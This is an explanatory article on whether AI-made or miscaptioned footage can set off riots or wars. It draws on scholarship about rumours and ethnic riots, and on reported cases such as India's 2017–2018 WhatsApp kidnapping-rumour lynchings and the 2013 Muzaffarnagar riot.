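# Fabricated Flashpoint Events: Can AI-Made Footage Start Riots or Wars?

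## What counts as a fabricated flashpoint

A fabricated flashpoint is a provocation that did not happen, or did not happen as shown, but is presented as real to people who might retaliate. It is often a massacre or an attack on a place of worship, but it can also be a leader's order to attack. Those who might retaliate range from a crowd in one town to a government with an army.

In a hypothetical case, a forty-second clip spreads through neighbourhood chat groups late at night in a tense town near a disputed border. It shows a shrine in flames and people running from the gate. The caption names the shrine, where the town's majority worships, and says that men from the minority set the fire with the caretaker locked inside. Most people across the border share the minority's religion, and their government has promised to protect it. In fact the shrine is standing and the caretaker is asleep.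 By one in the morning, thousands of people have seen the clip and a few dozen are out in the street, but nobody has gone to the shrine to check.

They may be about to start communal violence, meaning violence between groups that differ in religion, ethnicity or caste. A narrower term is the deadly ethnic riot. In *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), a report from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the scholar Donald Horowitz defines it as a sudden, intense and lethal attack by civilians of one ethnic group on civilians of another, whom the attackers choose for their group membership. Such an attack may involve some planning. "Ethnic" here covers religion, language, tribe and caste as well as race.

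The definition of a fabricated flashpoint doesn't depend on who made the clip or why, so someone who honestly misreads an old video can start one. A rumour, an unverified claim that spreads from person to person, is a wider category because some rumours prove true. If men from the minority really had burned the shrine, the clip would record a real provocation and fall outside the definition, even if its publisher wanted a riot. But if members of the majority had burned their own shrine and blamed the minority, the clip would meet the definition, because the caption would be false about who set the fire.

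### The forms it takes

The border-town clip shows an event that never happened. Its maker may have typed a description into a video generator to produce synthetic footage, meaning video, images or audio that someone made or altered with AI. The more familiar term, deepfake, fits such a clip badly. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), it commonly covers any realistic synthetic or heavily manipulated media, and its boundary with ordinary editing has blurred. Most scholars define it more narrowly. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. The transfer of one identity to another, as in a face swap, appeared in 95.3% of them, while complete synthesis, which meant inventing people, appeared in 5.9%. A clip of a burning building with nobody recognisable in it fits neither category.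 Indian law comes closer, because the rules in force since 20 February 2026 cover realistic synthetic portrayals of events as well as individuals, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

Suppose instead that a lamp did set fire to a curtain and the caretaker put it out with a bucket of water. A clip showing the whole roof burning would then exaggerate a real event. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for detecting video misinformation, lists manipulations of this kind, including splicing a generated segment into real footage and changing an event's apparent magnitude. A forger could also start from a single genuine photograph of the shrine. Liang, Ma and colleagues made test videos in a similar way for *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026),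 having video generators continue from the first frame of real crisis footage. Exaggeration is awkward to deny because officials must first admit that there was a fire.

Miscaptioned footage needs no AI. Someone might post a real, six-year-old video of a shrine fire in another country with tonight's date and the town's name. *MMMMM* (2026), a study of misinformation that combines text and images, classifies such posts separately from edited pictures because the image is intact but the post is wrong about the time, place, person or event. Software that looks for traces of AI generation will find none, so somebody has to track down the original.

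A recording can also provoke violence by announcing an attack. In a fabricated voice message, for example, the minority's best-known cleric might seem to tell followers to burn the shrine on Friday. Listeners who believe the message have a reason to strike before Friday, even though nothing has burned. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case between states, in which audio or video seems to reveal an invasion plan that the other side must then pre-empt. It also discusses forged orders from commanders to their own troops.

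One post can mix all of these, with a genuine first frame, generated flames, a forged voice and a false caption. Posts can also deceive by denying that a real image is authentic. *MMMMM* has a category for such denials, and the spread of fakes makes them easier to believe. Byman and colleagues call this the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the advantage a wrongdoer gains when real evidence can pass for fake.

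### From the clip to the reprisal

Several decisions lie between a clip on a phone and an attack by an army, and different people take them.

| Step | Who decides | What can stop the sequence there |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The maker, and the company that runs the generator | Limits on what the generator will produce; a public warning, before the clip appears, that someone is preparing it |
| Circulation | People who forward the clip, group administrators, platforms, editors | Removal, limits on forwarding, a choice not to share |
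| Belief | Each viewer; inside a government, its analysts | A visit to the site, a call to someone there, a denial from a person whom viewers trust |
| Mobilisation (gathering or arming in response) | Local leaders, organisers, and everyone who could stay at home | Leaders who call for calm, associations with members from both communities, visible police |
| Violence | The crowd and the police commander | A real prospect of arrest or armed resistance |
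| Retaliation by a state | Heads of government and military commanders | A second source, a code that authenticates orders, a call to the other government |

Many false reports get no further than the first few rows. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked, all with a proven or possible AI element. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause a specific harm. In 24 of these, too few people believed the claim. In 19 the topic was inconsequential, and in 17 the inaccuracy was too narrow to matter. In the other six, people believed the claim but lacked the capacity or motivation to act on it. These are estimates of potential harm in one country, from a sample that fact-checkers had picked, so the proportions are a poor guide to the border town. The underlying questions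 of whether anyone believes a claim, and whether those people can act on it, apply more readily. A large audience did not settle either question. Of the 22 items that passed a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm.

How many people must believe fabricated footage for it to become a flashpoint depends on the response. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that some consequences require tens of thousands of people to act and others only one. A riot needs a crowd, for example, but one person can carry out a revenge arson attack.

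At the step of belief, the check can be as simple as a telephone call. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of AI-made images as false evidence, recommends that viewers confirm crisis imagery with emergency authorities, or with a local source they contact independently, before anyone acts on it. In the town, that means waking the caretaker. Labelling footage as AI-generated is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The same study describes a post with a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, which was correctly labelled as AI-generated but still falsely claimed that a bridge had fallen. The Chinese authorities detained its publisher despite the label.

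Believing the clip is not enough to bring people into the street. A 2020 commentary from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argued that images of violence mobilise people partly through emotion and partly by showing them that others like themselves are already taking part. If so, a second clip showing the crowd gathering in the market square could matter as much as the clip of the fire. The commentary was about protest movements and predicted that deepfakes would weaken them, because people who doubt what they see have less reason to turn out. The same doubt could keep some of the town's residents at home.

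Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. In the border case, the conflict would escalate if the crowd killed members of the minority and the government across the border responded with shelling. Byman and colleagues recommend that governments be more suspicious of information from a single source and use verification codes from a separate source to show that an order is legitimate. They acknowledge that while careful analysts slow down, less careful ones fill the gap. Delay is hardest to accept under crisis instability, when each side gains by striking first if it expects the other to strike.

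The steps do not always happen in this sequence. A forged order can reach soldiers with no crowd involved, and a head of government can believe a clip that the town has ignored. The fabrication can also stop mattering partway through. Once the crowd has killed people, the government across the border has a real massacre to respond to, even if someone proves that the shrine never burned.

### Why shrines and massacres

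A fabricated fire at a shrine is more dangerous than one at a warehouse, and the political scientist Ron Hassner offers one account of why. In *What Is Sacred Space?*, Hassner (2021) rates holy places on two properties, centrality and vulnerability. Centrality is the degree to which a site offers believers contact with the divine, a divine presence and a sense of meaning. The more central a site is to a community's identity, the likelier the community is to act when someone challenges it. Vulnerability is the degree to which the community restricts who may enter and how they behave there. Greater vulnerability raises the risk that believers will read an outsider's presence or conduct as an offence. Hassner considers small local houses of worship much less attractive targets than the great temples they imitate. The same flames would therefore probably anger far more people if the caption named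 a national pilgrimage site than if it named a roadside chapel.

Psychologists describe something similar from the believer's side. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* defines sacred values as those that people resist trading for material gain and reason about as duties, without weighing costs and benefits. They can be secular, such as the nation, and people are more willing to use violence for them than for ordinary interests. If the shrine has this status, the mayor's offer to pay for repairs will not settle the matter. *What Sustains Wars* adds that people make the most extreme sacrifices for such values when their personal identity has fused with the group's. Both papers rely on research with fighters or people drawn to extremism, so their findings may not predict how an ordinary resident would react to a clip at midnight.

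The victims of a massacre stand for everyone who shares their identity. *Vicarious Retribution* describes how a person who was not harmed can retaliate for an attack on a fellow group member by targeting people who had no part in it. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* explains that people may see the members of another group as more or less interchangeable if it looks tightly knit, which makes it easier to punish one for what another did. In Horowitz's account, prior hatred also leads people to treat the act of a few as the act of a whole people, while USIP reports that private quarrels tend not to set off riots. The caption in the border town therefore blames "men from the minority" and gives no names.

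The harm also appears to be still happening or about to get worse. Horowitz found that rioters usually think they are responding to an attack, and often that they are defending themselves against a worse one. Someone who believes that a man is burning to death inside the shrine, or that the next street will be attacked before dawn, will not wait for the fire brigade's report before acting.

### Provocation, error and pretext

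A deliberate provocation is a fabrication whose maker knows it is false and wants someone to retaliate. In an honest error, the person who posts or forwards the report believes it. Researchers make a related distinction, set out by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, between disinformation and misinformation. Both are false or misleading, but the people who create and spread disinformation know it is false, while those who create and spread misinformation do not. Someone can also fake an event knowingly without wanting retaliation. For example, a person who fakes a shrine fire for advertising money knows it is fake but may have given no thought to a riot.

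Several people usually share the same clip. For example, a provocateur might post it, and half an hour later a woman might forward it to her sisters to warn them to stay indoors. A correction might change what she does next, but it will not change what the provocateur does.

Calling a clip a fabricated flashpoint does not settle whether it caused the violence. The precipitating event of a riot is the real or imagined incident that rioters say they are responding to. That event is a trigger if the violence would not have broken out without it, and a pretext if people had already planned the violence and needed a reason to give for it.

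The political scientist Paul Brass makes the strongest case for looking at pretexts in *On the Study of Riots, Pogroms, and Genocide* (2002). Drawing mainly on India, he argues that recurring riots resemble theatrical productions, with phases of preparation, enactment and explanation. People he calls "fire tenders" keep tension between the groups alive, and "conversion specialists" address the crowd and signal whether and when to begin. Afterwards, politicians and the local press blame an inflamed public. Such people could use a clip of a burning shrine as the signal to begin and later as the explanation for the riot.

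Horowitz accepts that some riots are well organised and others spontaneous, but he doubts that manipulation and calculation can explain why these attacks are so intense or why so many people join in willingly. A single riot can include both organisers and people who join spontaneously. If a few men had collected petrol and a list of the minority's addresses the week before, the clip was a pretext for them, but it was a trigger for neighbours who came out because of what they saw on their phones. A live video from the shrine at midnight might send the neighbours home, while the men with the petrol might look for another pretext.

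## How rumours lead to riots

Rumours of an attack come before nearly every deadly ethnic riot, but scholars disagree about whether they help cause it. In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot*, Horowitz argued that they do. He compared about 150 riots in some 50 countries, mainly in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union, with about 50 control cases, where a riot could have broken out but did not. The controls matter because a feature that all riots share may be just as common in towns that stay calm.

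According to USIP, Horowitz concluded that four conditions together best explain these riots:

- The attackers' group feels antipathy or hatred towards the other group, though the hostility need not be old.
- Something happens, or seems to happen, that enrages them.
- They feel strongly that killing is justified.
- They judge the risk to themselves to be low, often because the police seem unlikely to act and the victims can't fight back.

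A fabricated clip of a burning shrine could supply the enraging event and the justification for violence within minutes, but it could not create hatred overnight, and it has no direct effect on the police. If Horowitz is right, such a clip is most dangerous in a town that already has hatred and lax policing.

### What a false report supplies

Rumours about what the other group has done very often spread immediately before the violence, as Horowitz explained in *Group Loyalty and Ethnic Violence*, a talk on the same research. The rumours may be that the other group has poisoned the water supply, mutilated women, or raised an army that is already on the march. Such stories are almost always wholly false. When there has been a real fight, rumours turn an injury into a death and one death into many. The plots also recur from country to country, so a forger could reuse a familiar one. USIP cites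 rumours of a Tamil army coming to invade southern Sri Lanka and an Ibo army heading for northern Nigeria, neither of which existed.

These stories let the attackers believe they are responding to a threat or a wrong. A man who would never burn a neighbour's house out of dislike may do it if he thinks the neighbour's cousins are coming to burn his. Rioters may also see themselves as punishing a crime that the government has ignored, or as fighting a war, in which nobody judges each killing separately. The rumour often describes the same violence that the crowd is about to commit.

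For the same reason, Horowitz doubts that just any incident can start a riot. The incident has to look like both a threat to the whole group and a justification for violence. He thinks it must also convince people who stay at home, because these riots depend on approval from the society around the rioters. Most participants are ordinary young working-class men who go back to their jobs afterwards, and their neighbours tend to say that the victims brought it on themselves.

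Crowds that reason badly about a threat are still good at judging their own safety. Horowitz told a USIP audience that he knew of no case in which more rioters died than people they had targeted. In 1990, anti-Russian violence flared in a city in Tuva, then an autonomous republic of the Soviet Union, until the police removed one of the conditions for a riot by making clear that they would not tolerate it. Those who still wanted to kill Russians turned to individual murders.

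Horowitz found that rumours preceded nearly all riots, but judging the danger of a single clip requires knowing what share of rumours are followed by riots. That share may well be small. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, describes a rumour in the French town of Orléans around 1969 that dress shops, mainly Jewish-owned, were drugging young women and selling them abroad. The town seemed close to violence. Officials and civic groups campaigned against the story and no riot followed, although residents later told researchers that there was no smoke without fire.

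Corrections probably work better before a riot starts. *Running Amok*, a hostile Los Angeles Times review of Horowitz's book, quotes his warning that crowds are very unlikely to heed better information once a riot is under way.

### Why some rumours spread

The best-known account of why rumours circulate comes from the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who proposed a "basic law of rumour" in the 1940s:

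R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. Because i and a are multiplied, a rumour needs both. At one in the morning, the shrine fire is both important to people and highly ambiguous. For a woman who can see the undamaged roof from her kitchen, there is no ambiguity, so the product is zero however much she cares about the shrine.

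The "law" has a weaker basis than its name suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from studies of rumour, according to Arts & Opinion. Importance proved hard to measure, and the formula ignored emotion, so the psychologist Ralph Rosnow later added anxiety. Researchers who still use the two original factors now add others. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists several, including distrust of official information, repetition (which makes a claim easier to believe) and novelty (which wears off).

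Terry Ann Knopf, who studied rumours in the American urban riots of 1967 to 1969, raised a more basic objection. As Donovan explains, Knopf thought that much of the ambiguity comes from the conflict itself. People in a town without hostile groups would probably blame a fire at a shrine on an electrical fault, while people in the border town immediately ask who did it. If so, hostility raises both importance and ambiguity, the two terms that Allport and Postman multiplied, and the rumour is less a cause than a sign of trouble. Knopf told CityLab (2015) that rumours are "a symptom of all the underlying causes we know about".

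Another limit of the formula, when applied to footage, is that it predicts only how much people will talk, not whether they will attack. A convincing clip may lead people to riot because it makes them falsely certain of what happened, even though the formula implies that the rumour should weaken as ambiguity falls.

### Models of rumour and conflict

It is hard to tell from observation alone whether violent rumours always survive or need particular conditions. *Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence* (Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski, 2009) therefore used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals interact under set rules. The researchers varied the characteristics of simulated leaders and followers, including how extreme the leaders' beliefs were and how often leaders interacted with followers, and observed whether a rumour that promoted violence survived.

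In simulations of a single group, violent rumours sometimes died out, but they could also spread without leaders. They survived best when leaders held extreme beliefs and were in frequent contact with their followers. The researchers then added a rival group and allowed limited contact between the two. In some of these runs, leaders on one side who persistently urged moderation kept rumours low on both sides. When rival leaders competed to be more extreme, rumours survived much more often in both groups. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and a rumour that survives may not lead to violence. Still, they suggest that a cleric's steady appeals for calm could also help people in a rival group who would never listen to that cleric.

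A later paper, *The GBN-Dialogue Model of Outgroup-Negative Rumor Transmission* (Brooks, DiFonzo and Ross, 2013), models single conversations. In its model, the chance that one person passes a hostile rumour to another depends on their group memberships, belief in the rumour and the rumour's novelty.

Neither model explains why someone who hears a rumour would decide to fight. Basu, Dutta and Shekhar (2014), in *Ethnic Conflicts, Rumours and an Informed Agent*, treat that decision as a game between two ethnic groups of equal size. Some members of each group always fight. The rest choose, and conflict breaks out if the fighters in either group exceed a threshold. The chance of winning equals a group's share of all the fighters. Someone with a choice receives these payoffs:

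| | Conflict, own side wins | Conflict, own side loses | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | α | −β + ε | −γ |
| Stays out | −β | −β | α + δ |

All the Greek letters are positive and ε is small. Peace is the best outcome because it gives α + δ, while winning gives only α. But once conflict is certain, people do better by fighting than by staying out, whether their side wins or loses. People therefore want to do what they expect everyone else to do.

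Some invented numbers show how a rumour can upset this. Suppose the threshold is 40%. In a calm town 20% of each group always fight, so peace is possible, while in a dangerous town 50% do, so conflict is certain. Residents think there is a 90% chance that their town is calm. An alarming rumour reaches 10% of calm towns and 60% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing it lowers their estimate of that chance to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.06), or 60%. In the model, a rumour that shifts beliefs far enough leaves only one equilibrium, in which everybody fights.

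Now suppose someone who knows the truth, like the caretaker, starts telling people. Those he tells learn that the story is false but still have to guess what their neighbours will do. If he can reach only a few people, they expect most of the others to fight and so fight too, despite knowing that the shrine is standing. If everyone knows that he can reach a large share of the town, those he tells can assume that many others have also heard, and they can safely stay at home. Basu and colleagues conclude that privately knowing a rumour is false is sometimes not enough to keep people from fighting, and that a denial on television or radio has an advantage because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too.

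They say this partly explains why about 70% of Hindu-Muslim conflicts in India between 1950 and 1995, and more than 96% of the deaths, were in urban areas. In a village, one honest witness can reach nearly everyone. They concede that other factors contribute, such as some villages having only one group. The result also depends on the witness being honest. If everyone knows that the witness favours one group and would help it win a fight that looked unavoidable, then under the model's conditions peace survives only in an equilibrium that a small change would destroy. In the border town, a caretaker from the majority may be a better witness to the minority's innocence than anyone in the minority.

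The game assumes that people update their beliefs correctly. Evidence from Syria suggests that this is hard in a war. *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (Schon, 2020) draws on more than 200 interviews with Syrian refugees in Jordan and Turkey. People tried to check what they heard by thinking it through, judging its source and discussing it with others, but they usually could not separate evidence from the stories that rival elites were promoting. Their efforts did limit what propaganda the elites could spread. The study covers how refugees said they judged information in a civil war, so it is a better guide to belief than to who joins a riot.

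### Rumours as tools

Brass rejects the idea that Indian riots are spontaneous or "responsive to provocation" (*Brass on anti-Muslim violence in India*, 2020). In towns where riots keep recurring, he sees an "institutionalised riot system", a network that can produce a riot when it is useful. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India*, he describes preparation there as continuous. Rumour-mongers have a regular role in the network, alongside propagandists, recruiters and thugs.

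Brass's main evidence comes from decades of research in Aligarh, a city in northern India. *Politics by other means* (Hansen, 2006) reports that riots there broke out repeatedly in only four or five localities, and that each locality had experienced specialists, active in business, politics and religious organisations, who could turn rumours into local mobilisation. Hostile stories presumably circulated well beyond these localities, which on this reading differed from the rest of the city in having somebody able to use the stories. Brass found a similar system in Meerut, another northern city. His *Development of an Institutionalised Riot System in Meerut City, 1961 to 1982* compares two riots 20 years apart to explain why the later violence was more intense and deadly, and argues that such systems become active during political campaigns or elections.

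Hansen admires the work but thinks the theory comes close to a tautology. If a riot breaks out where no system exists, Brass can call it the first step in building one, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory. Another contributor to the same review symposium, the political scientist Roger Petersen, asked why the public keeps taking part in riots that others stage. Brass replied that ordinary people play an active part, anticipating the next riot and preparing to cope with it or join in. That reply partly supports Horowitz, who thinks it matters more to ask why ordinary people would kill than why someone would manipulate them into it. In his view, the demand for violence already exists, and manipulators who find nobody willing to kill will look for other opportunities.

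Wilkinson's argument is easier to test. In *The Electoral Incentives for Ethnic Violence*, Wilkinson (2004) argues that politicians often plan riots to make ethnic identity matter more to voters, so that a winning coalition forms around it. Electoral incentives in the constituency influence where violence starts, but whether it continues depends on the government that controls the police. That government will stop a riot if letting it continue would lose it votes, so it has good reason to send the police when it needs the minority's support. In *Votes and Violence*, Wilkinson found that electoral factors accounted for most of the variation in Hindu-Muslim riots between Indian states.

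The 2002 violence in Gujarat allowed a closer test because a single event set it off across the state. A fire on a train killed 59 people, mainly Hindu volunteers, and the state government called it a pre-planned terrorist attack before anyone had investigated. *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence* (Dhattiwala and Biggs, 2012) used newspaper reports to compare 216 towns and rural areas. Killings of Muslims were most likely where the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, faced the closest electoral competition. They were less likely where it was weakest, and least likely where it was strong. At the next election, the BJP's vote rose most in the districts with the worst violence, and police chiefs from those districts were more likely to be promoted.

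The news of the fire reached the whole state, so it cannot explain that pattern, though the killing might not have started without it. The pattern also doesn't establish what the attackers believed. Wilkinson's theory mostly explains Horowitz's fourth condition, the low risk from the police, and leaves open why so many people were willing to kill once the risk was low. The two sides nearly agree about prevention. Horowitz thinks that police can deter riots by raising the risk to rioters, and Brass insists that a competent local administration with the state government's backing can prevent or quickly stop the kind of riot he studied.

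### Cause or pretext

Under both accounts, a rumour should precede nearly every riot, because a sincere crowd needs a reason to riot and organisers need a reason to give the crowd. Telling the accounts apart requires evidence of what happens when only the rumour changes.

Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024), in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, tested whether the truth of a rumour affects support for mob violence. They reasoned that it should not if rumours merely give an excuse to people who already favour violence. They played audio news reports of mob attacks, modelled on real ones, to 1,800 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 in Punjab, Pakistan. Some listeners also heard that journalists had found the rumour behind the attack baseless. That correction reduced support for the attackers by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan, and prior distrust of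 the other group did not weaken the effect.

So the truth of a rumour matters to the wider public, whose approval Horowitz considers essential. The exception was beef smuggling, the most politically charged accusation in India. Correcting rumours about it did not change support for violence, so these rumours look more like a pretext. The study measured what people thought of attacks that had already happened, and no participant had to decide whether to join one. Political Science Now's *Rumor Has It* points out that the correction was also deliberately stronger than the short fact-checks people usually see online. In another paper, *Seeds of Discord*, the same researchers (Siddiqui, Chauchard and Badrinathan) acknowledge that little is known about whom such rumours are most likely to mobilise.

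A direct test would compare two towns with similar politics and police, only one of which received the clip, perhaps because a phone mast failed in the other. If only the town with the clip rioted, the clip probably mattered. If both rioted, each with its own story about the minority, the clip was probably a pretext. Dated messages could also show whether the planning began before the clip appeared. Records of what organisers did after a successful correction would help too. It would support Brass if they soon found another story, and Horowitz if they gave up because nobody came.

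The reverse comparison, of different cities facing the same provocation, favours local explanations. In December 1992 an estimated 200 to 300 million people in India watched television coverage of Hindu militants destroying a mosque in Ayodhya. The footage was genuine and seen almost everywhere, but USIP reports that some cities then had riots and others stayed peaceful. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney attributes the difference mainly to civic ties between Hindus and Muslims.

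Horowitz's account implies that plentiful false footage would lead to more riots, but only where antipathy is strong and the police are unlikely to act. Even there, the increase could be modest. People believed rumours of marching armies without seeing pictures of them, so footage would raise the risk only if it persuaded people who would have doubted a neighbour's word, or reached them before anyone could check it.

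The game suggests that the effect of fabricated clips may have a limit. If they became as common in calm towns as in dangerous ones, a rational resident would learn nothing from seeing one, and in the invented example would still put the chance that the town is calm at 90%. The worst period would then be when clips are already common but viewers still treat them as rare. Schon's interviews give little reason to expect that period to be short.

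If Brass and Wilkinson are right, riot organisers have never lacked stories, so having more of them should change little. Riots should still cluster around close elections and in towns with experienced riot specialists, with clips replacing older rumours. Easily made footage could weaken that pattern if it let people without a network draw a crowd. Neither Brass nor Wilkinson could easily explain riots that followed a false clip in places with safe seats and no history of organised violence.

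## Riots and lynchings that followed false messages

Between January 2017 and July 2018, mobs across India killed about thirty people they mistook for child kidnappers. Many of the attackers had seen or heard warnings spread on WhatsApp, a messaging service with more than 200 million users in the country, and some newspapers called the killings the "WhatsApp lynchings". Most of the victims were strangers passing through, so these were not communal riots, but they show how false reports can lead to killing without AI. Journalists, researchers and courts have examined several of the cases closely.

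### Strangers taken for kidnappers

Much of the footage was real. In one clip that circulated in June 2018, a man on a motorbike snatches a child from the street, and the messages sent with it placed the crime in Bangalore. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* traced it to a safety film by a child welfare group in Pakistan. In the original, the "kidnapper" brings the child back and holds up a sign about how quickly someone could take a child in Karachi, but somebody had cut off that ending. The BBC estimated that mobs killed ten people after the clip spread.

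Another video combined a Hindi voice-over about organ thieves with photographs of dead children laid out in rows. The Pulitzer Center reported that the children had died in a chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria, in August 2013. Other warnings were forged police bulletins.

Local details in false messages made the danger seem close. In the Karbi Anglong district of Assam, in north-eastern India, Facebook posts warned that five kidnappers from the state of Bihar had already struck several times in the district capital. The news site Scroll found that the posts had been appearing for about two weeks and that young men had begun standing guard at night. On 7 June 2018, villagers twice chased suspected kidnappers and caught nobody. The next evening, a mob beat to death Abhijit Nath and Nilotpal Das, two friends from Guwahati who had driven into the area to see a waterfall. Das had dreadlocks, and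 according to a local superstition, child kidnappers were men who dressed as women.

The worst of these attacks came on 1 July in Rainpada, a hamlet of about a thousand people in Maharashtra. At about nine in the morning, five men from a nomadic group got off a bus on their way to the weekly market and gave a young girl a biscuit. A 22-year-old student stopped and questioned them. Others joined in, and the questioning turned into a beating. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* reports that a small group pleaded with the crowd to wait for the police. A few residents then got the five men into the village council office and locked them in for their own safety. The crowd broke down the door and killed them all. The police had set out just after eleven and took almost an hour to arrive. According to Modak, the men had told the local police beforehand that they were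 there to beg.

About twelve hours later, a mob in Malegaon, a town in the next district, attacked a family of five that included a two-year-old. The police managed to rescue the family, Scroll reported.

The delay between message and violence depends on when one starts counting. A police officer said the rumours had circulated for about a week before the Rainpada killings, but a member of the village council had been hearing them for months, and a man from a village 45 miles away had received the Syrian photographs in May. By then parents in nearby hamlets were staying home from the fields to watch their children, and a biscuit was enough to turn that fear on five particular people.

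### Counting the dead

No official body kept a tally, so journalists compiled their own from news reports, and their totals differ. IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, published the most detailed count, which appears in *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018) by the fact-checking site BOOM. BOOM made a separate list for *Dhule Lynching Takes Death Toll Due To Fake News To 23* and confirmed some of the details by phoning district police. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gave a slightly higher figure.

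| Source of the count | Period | Deaths | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaSpend | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | 33 | 69, fatal or not |
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | 31 | 23, all fatal |
| BOOM | January to 1 July 2018 | 23 | 18 |
| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 | 29 | 16 |
| Lowy Institute | January 2017 to mid-2018 | 36 | About 70 |

Some of the differences come from the outlets' rules for what to count. The BBC included a death only if a news site and a wire agency, or at least three news sites, had reported it. BuzzFeed News counted only lynchings that officials blamed on misinformation on WhatsApp. Other differences look like errors. IndiaSpend gave a total of 33 deaths, but its figures of 11 for 2017 and 24 for 2018 add up to 35.

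The apparent surge is harder to judge than the total. IndiaSpend searched English-language news back to 2010 and found just one such attack before 2017. The rumours may have been new, or national newspapers may not have covered killings in remote villages until the subject became a story. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, when few villagers had smartphones.

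Similar rumours spread again in August 2019, a year after WhatsApp limited forwarding in India, and Scroll reported that mobs in Bihar killed five people over them.

### What the warnings contributed

The term "WhatsApp lynchings" overstates the evidence. IndiaSpend's sources attributed 77% of the 69 attacks to false news on social media, but they named WhatsApp as the source of the rumour in only 19. Those attributions came from press reports, and nobody had systematically checked what the attackers had seen. Dey's *A rumour, a lynching in India and a long wait for justice* reports that India's federal government said in 2018 that no evidence linked the killings to online rumours.

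The link between the videos and the killings in Rainpada is fairly strong. The district's police chief told BuzzFeed News that 26 of the 28 people arrested were aged between 20 and 25 and used WhatsApp. BuzzFeed News also reported that each suspect had admitted to the attack and mentioned the videos. But defence lawyers had an interest in presenting their clients as frightened parents, and a jailer told the Pulitzer Center that all the prisoners denied taking part. A court later gave seven men life sentences, and the judge blamed rumours on social media for the killings. Still, a murder trial has to establish who struck the blows, which it can do without working out what the crowd would have done if it hadn't seen the videos.

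People could hear the rumours without a phone. The council member couldn't read and had never used WhatsApp, but he had been hearing them for months from neighbours and their children. A student from another village explained that people who had moved to the cities forwarded the messages to village groups, and the messages then spread by word of mouth.

In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji, Bhat and colleagues studied why people pass such messages on, using focus groups and expert interviews held in four large states in 2019. A WhatsApp research award funded the work. They concluded that prejudice explained the spread of messages against minorities better than ignorance or inexperience with technology did. People forwarded child-kidnapping rumours, by contrast, out of a general mistrust of strangers and a strong trust in the sender and the group. Respect for the sender often kept even people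 with doubts from reporting a message. The researchers thought that public debate had overestimated the role of technology and underestimated that of television, politicians' speeches and local conditions. The study relies on what users said about themselves, and they may have been less willing to admit to prejudice than to trust in the sender.

Sometimes the rumour may have been a pretext. On 18 May 2017, mobs near Jamshedpur, in Jharkhand, killed four Muslim cattle traders in and around one village and three Hindu men in another. A state inquiry blamed kidnapping rumours for both attacks, but concluded that the villagers who killed the Hindus had used the rumour as cover for a land dispute. The Caravan's *A Jharkhand government probe into 2017 lynchings* (2019) notes that the inquiry disclosed no evidence for this, and accuses it of bias against the Muslim victims and of ignoring signs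 that their killings were planned. Between 500 and 1,000 people attacked the Muslim men, in a village of about fifty families, and witnesses said groups had taken up positions to keep police reinforcements out. An activist who investigated the killings said one of the accused also traded cattle and saw the dead men as rivals.

Nothing comparable has come to light about Karbi Anglong, although the police arrested a man as a Facebook instigator, according to Newslaundry. The trial court found that 150 to 200 people had gathered and that at least 50 had joined in the attack. The police arrested 48 people, three of them juveniles, The Wire reported. In April 2026, nearly eight years after the attack, the court convicted 20 of the other 45 and acquitted 25 for lack of evidence. Those convicted received life sentences, according to NDTV.

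### A lynching video in Muzaffarnagar

A miscaptioned video played a part in the 2013 communal riot in the Muzaffarnagar district of Uttar Pradesh. On 27 August, two Hindu cousins killed a Muslim man in the village of Kawal, and a Muslim crowd then killed the cousins. A video soon spread on WhatsApp and YouTube with a caption presenting it as the cousins' brutal killing. It showed a different killing, which had apparently taken place in Pakistan about a year earlier. Ten days after the deaths in Kawal, people gathered for a mass meeting and Hindu mobs began attacking Muslim homes. By mid-September, 62 people were dead, 42 of them Muslims, and more than 50,000 had fled.

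A judicial commission led by Vishnu Sahai, a retired judge, called the clip "one of the potent reasons" for the riots, according to Rediff (2015). DailyO reported that the commission held a BJP state legislator and 229 others who had shared the clip responsible for inciting hatred. Rediff reported that a police inquiry found the legislator had helped to upload the video, while NDTV said he had allegedly "liked" it.

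The commission did not try to separate the clip's effect from that of the other events of those ten days. It also listed inflammatory speeches by leaders of both communities among the main causes, according to India TV, and held the district police chief and a local intelligence inspector directly responsible. The newspaper Deccan Herald called the report evasive about both the causes and the perpetrators.

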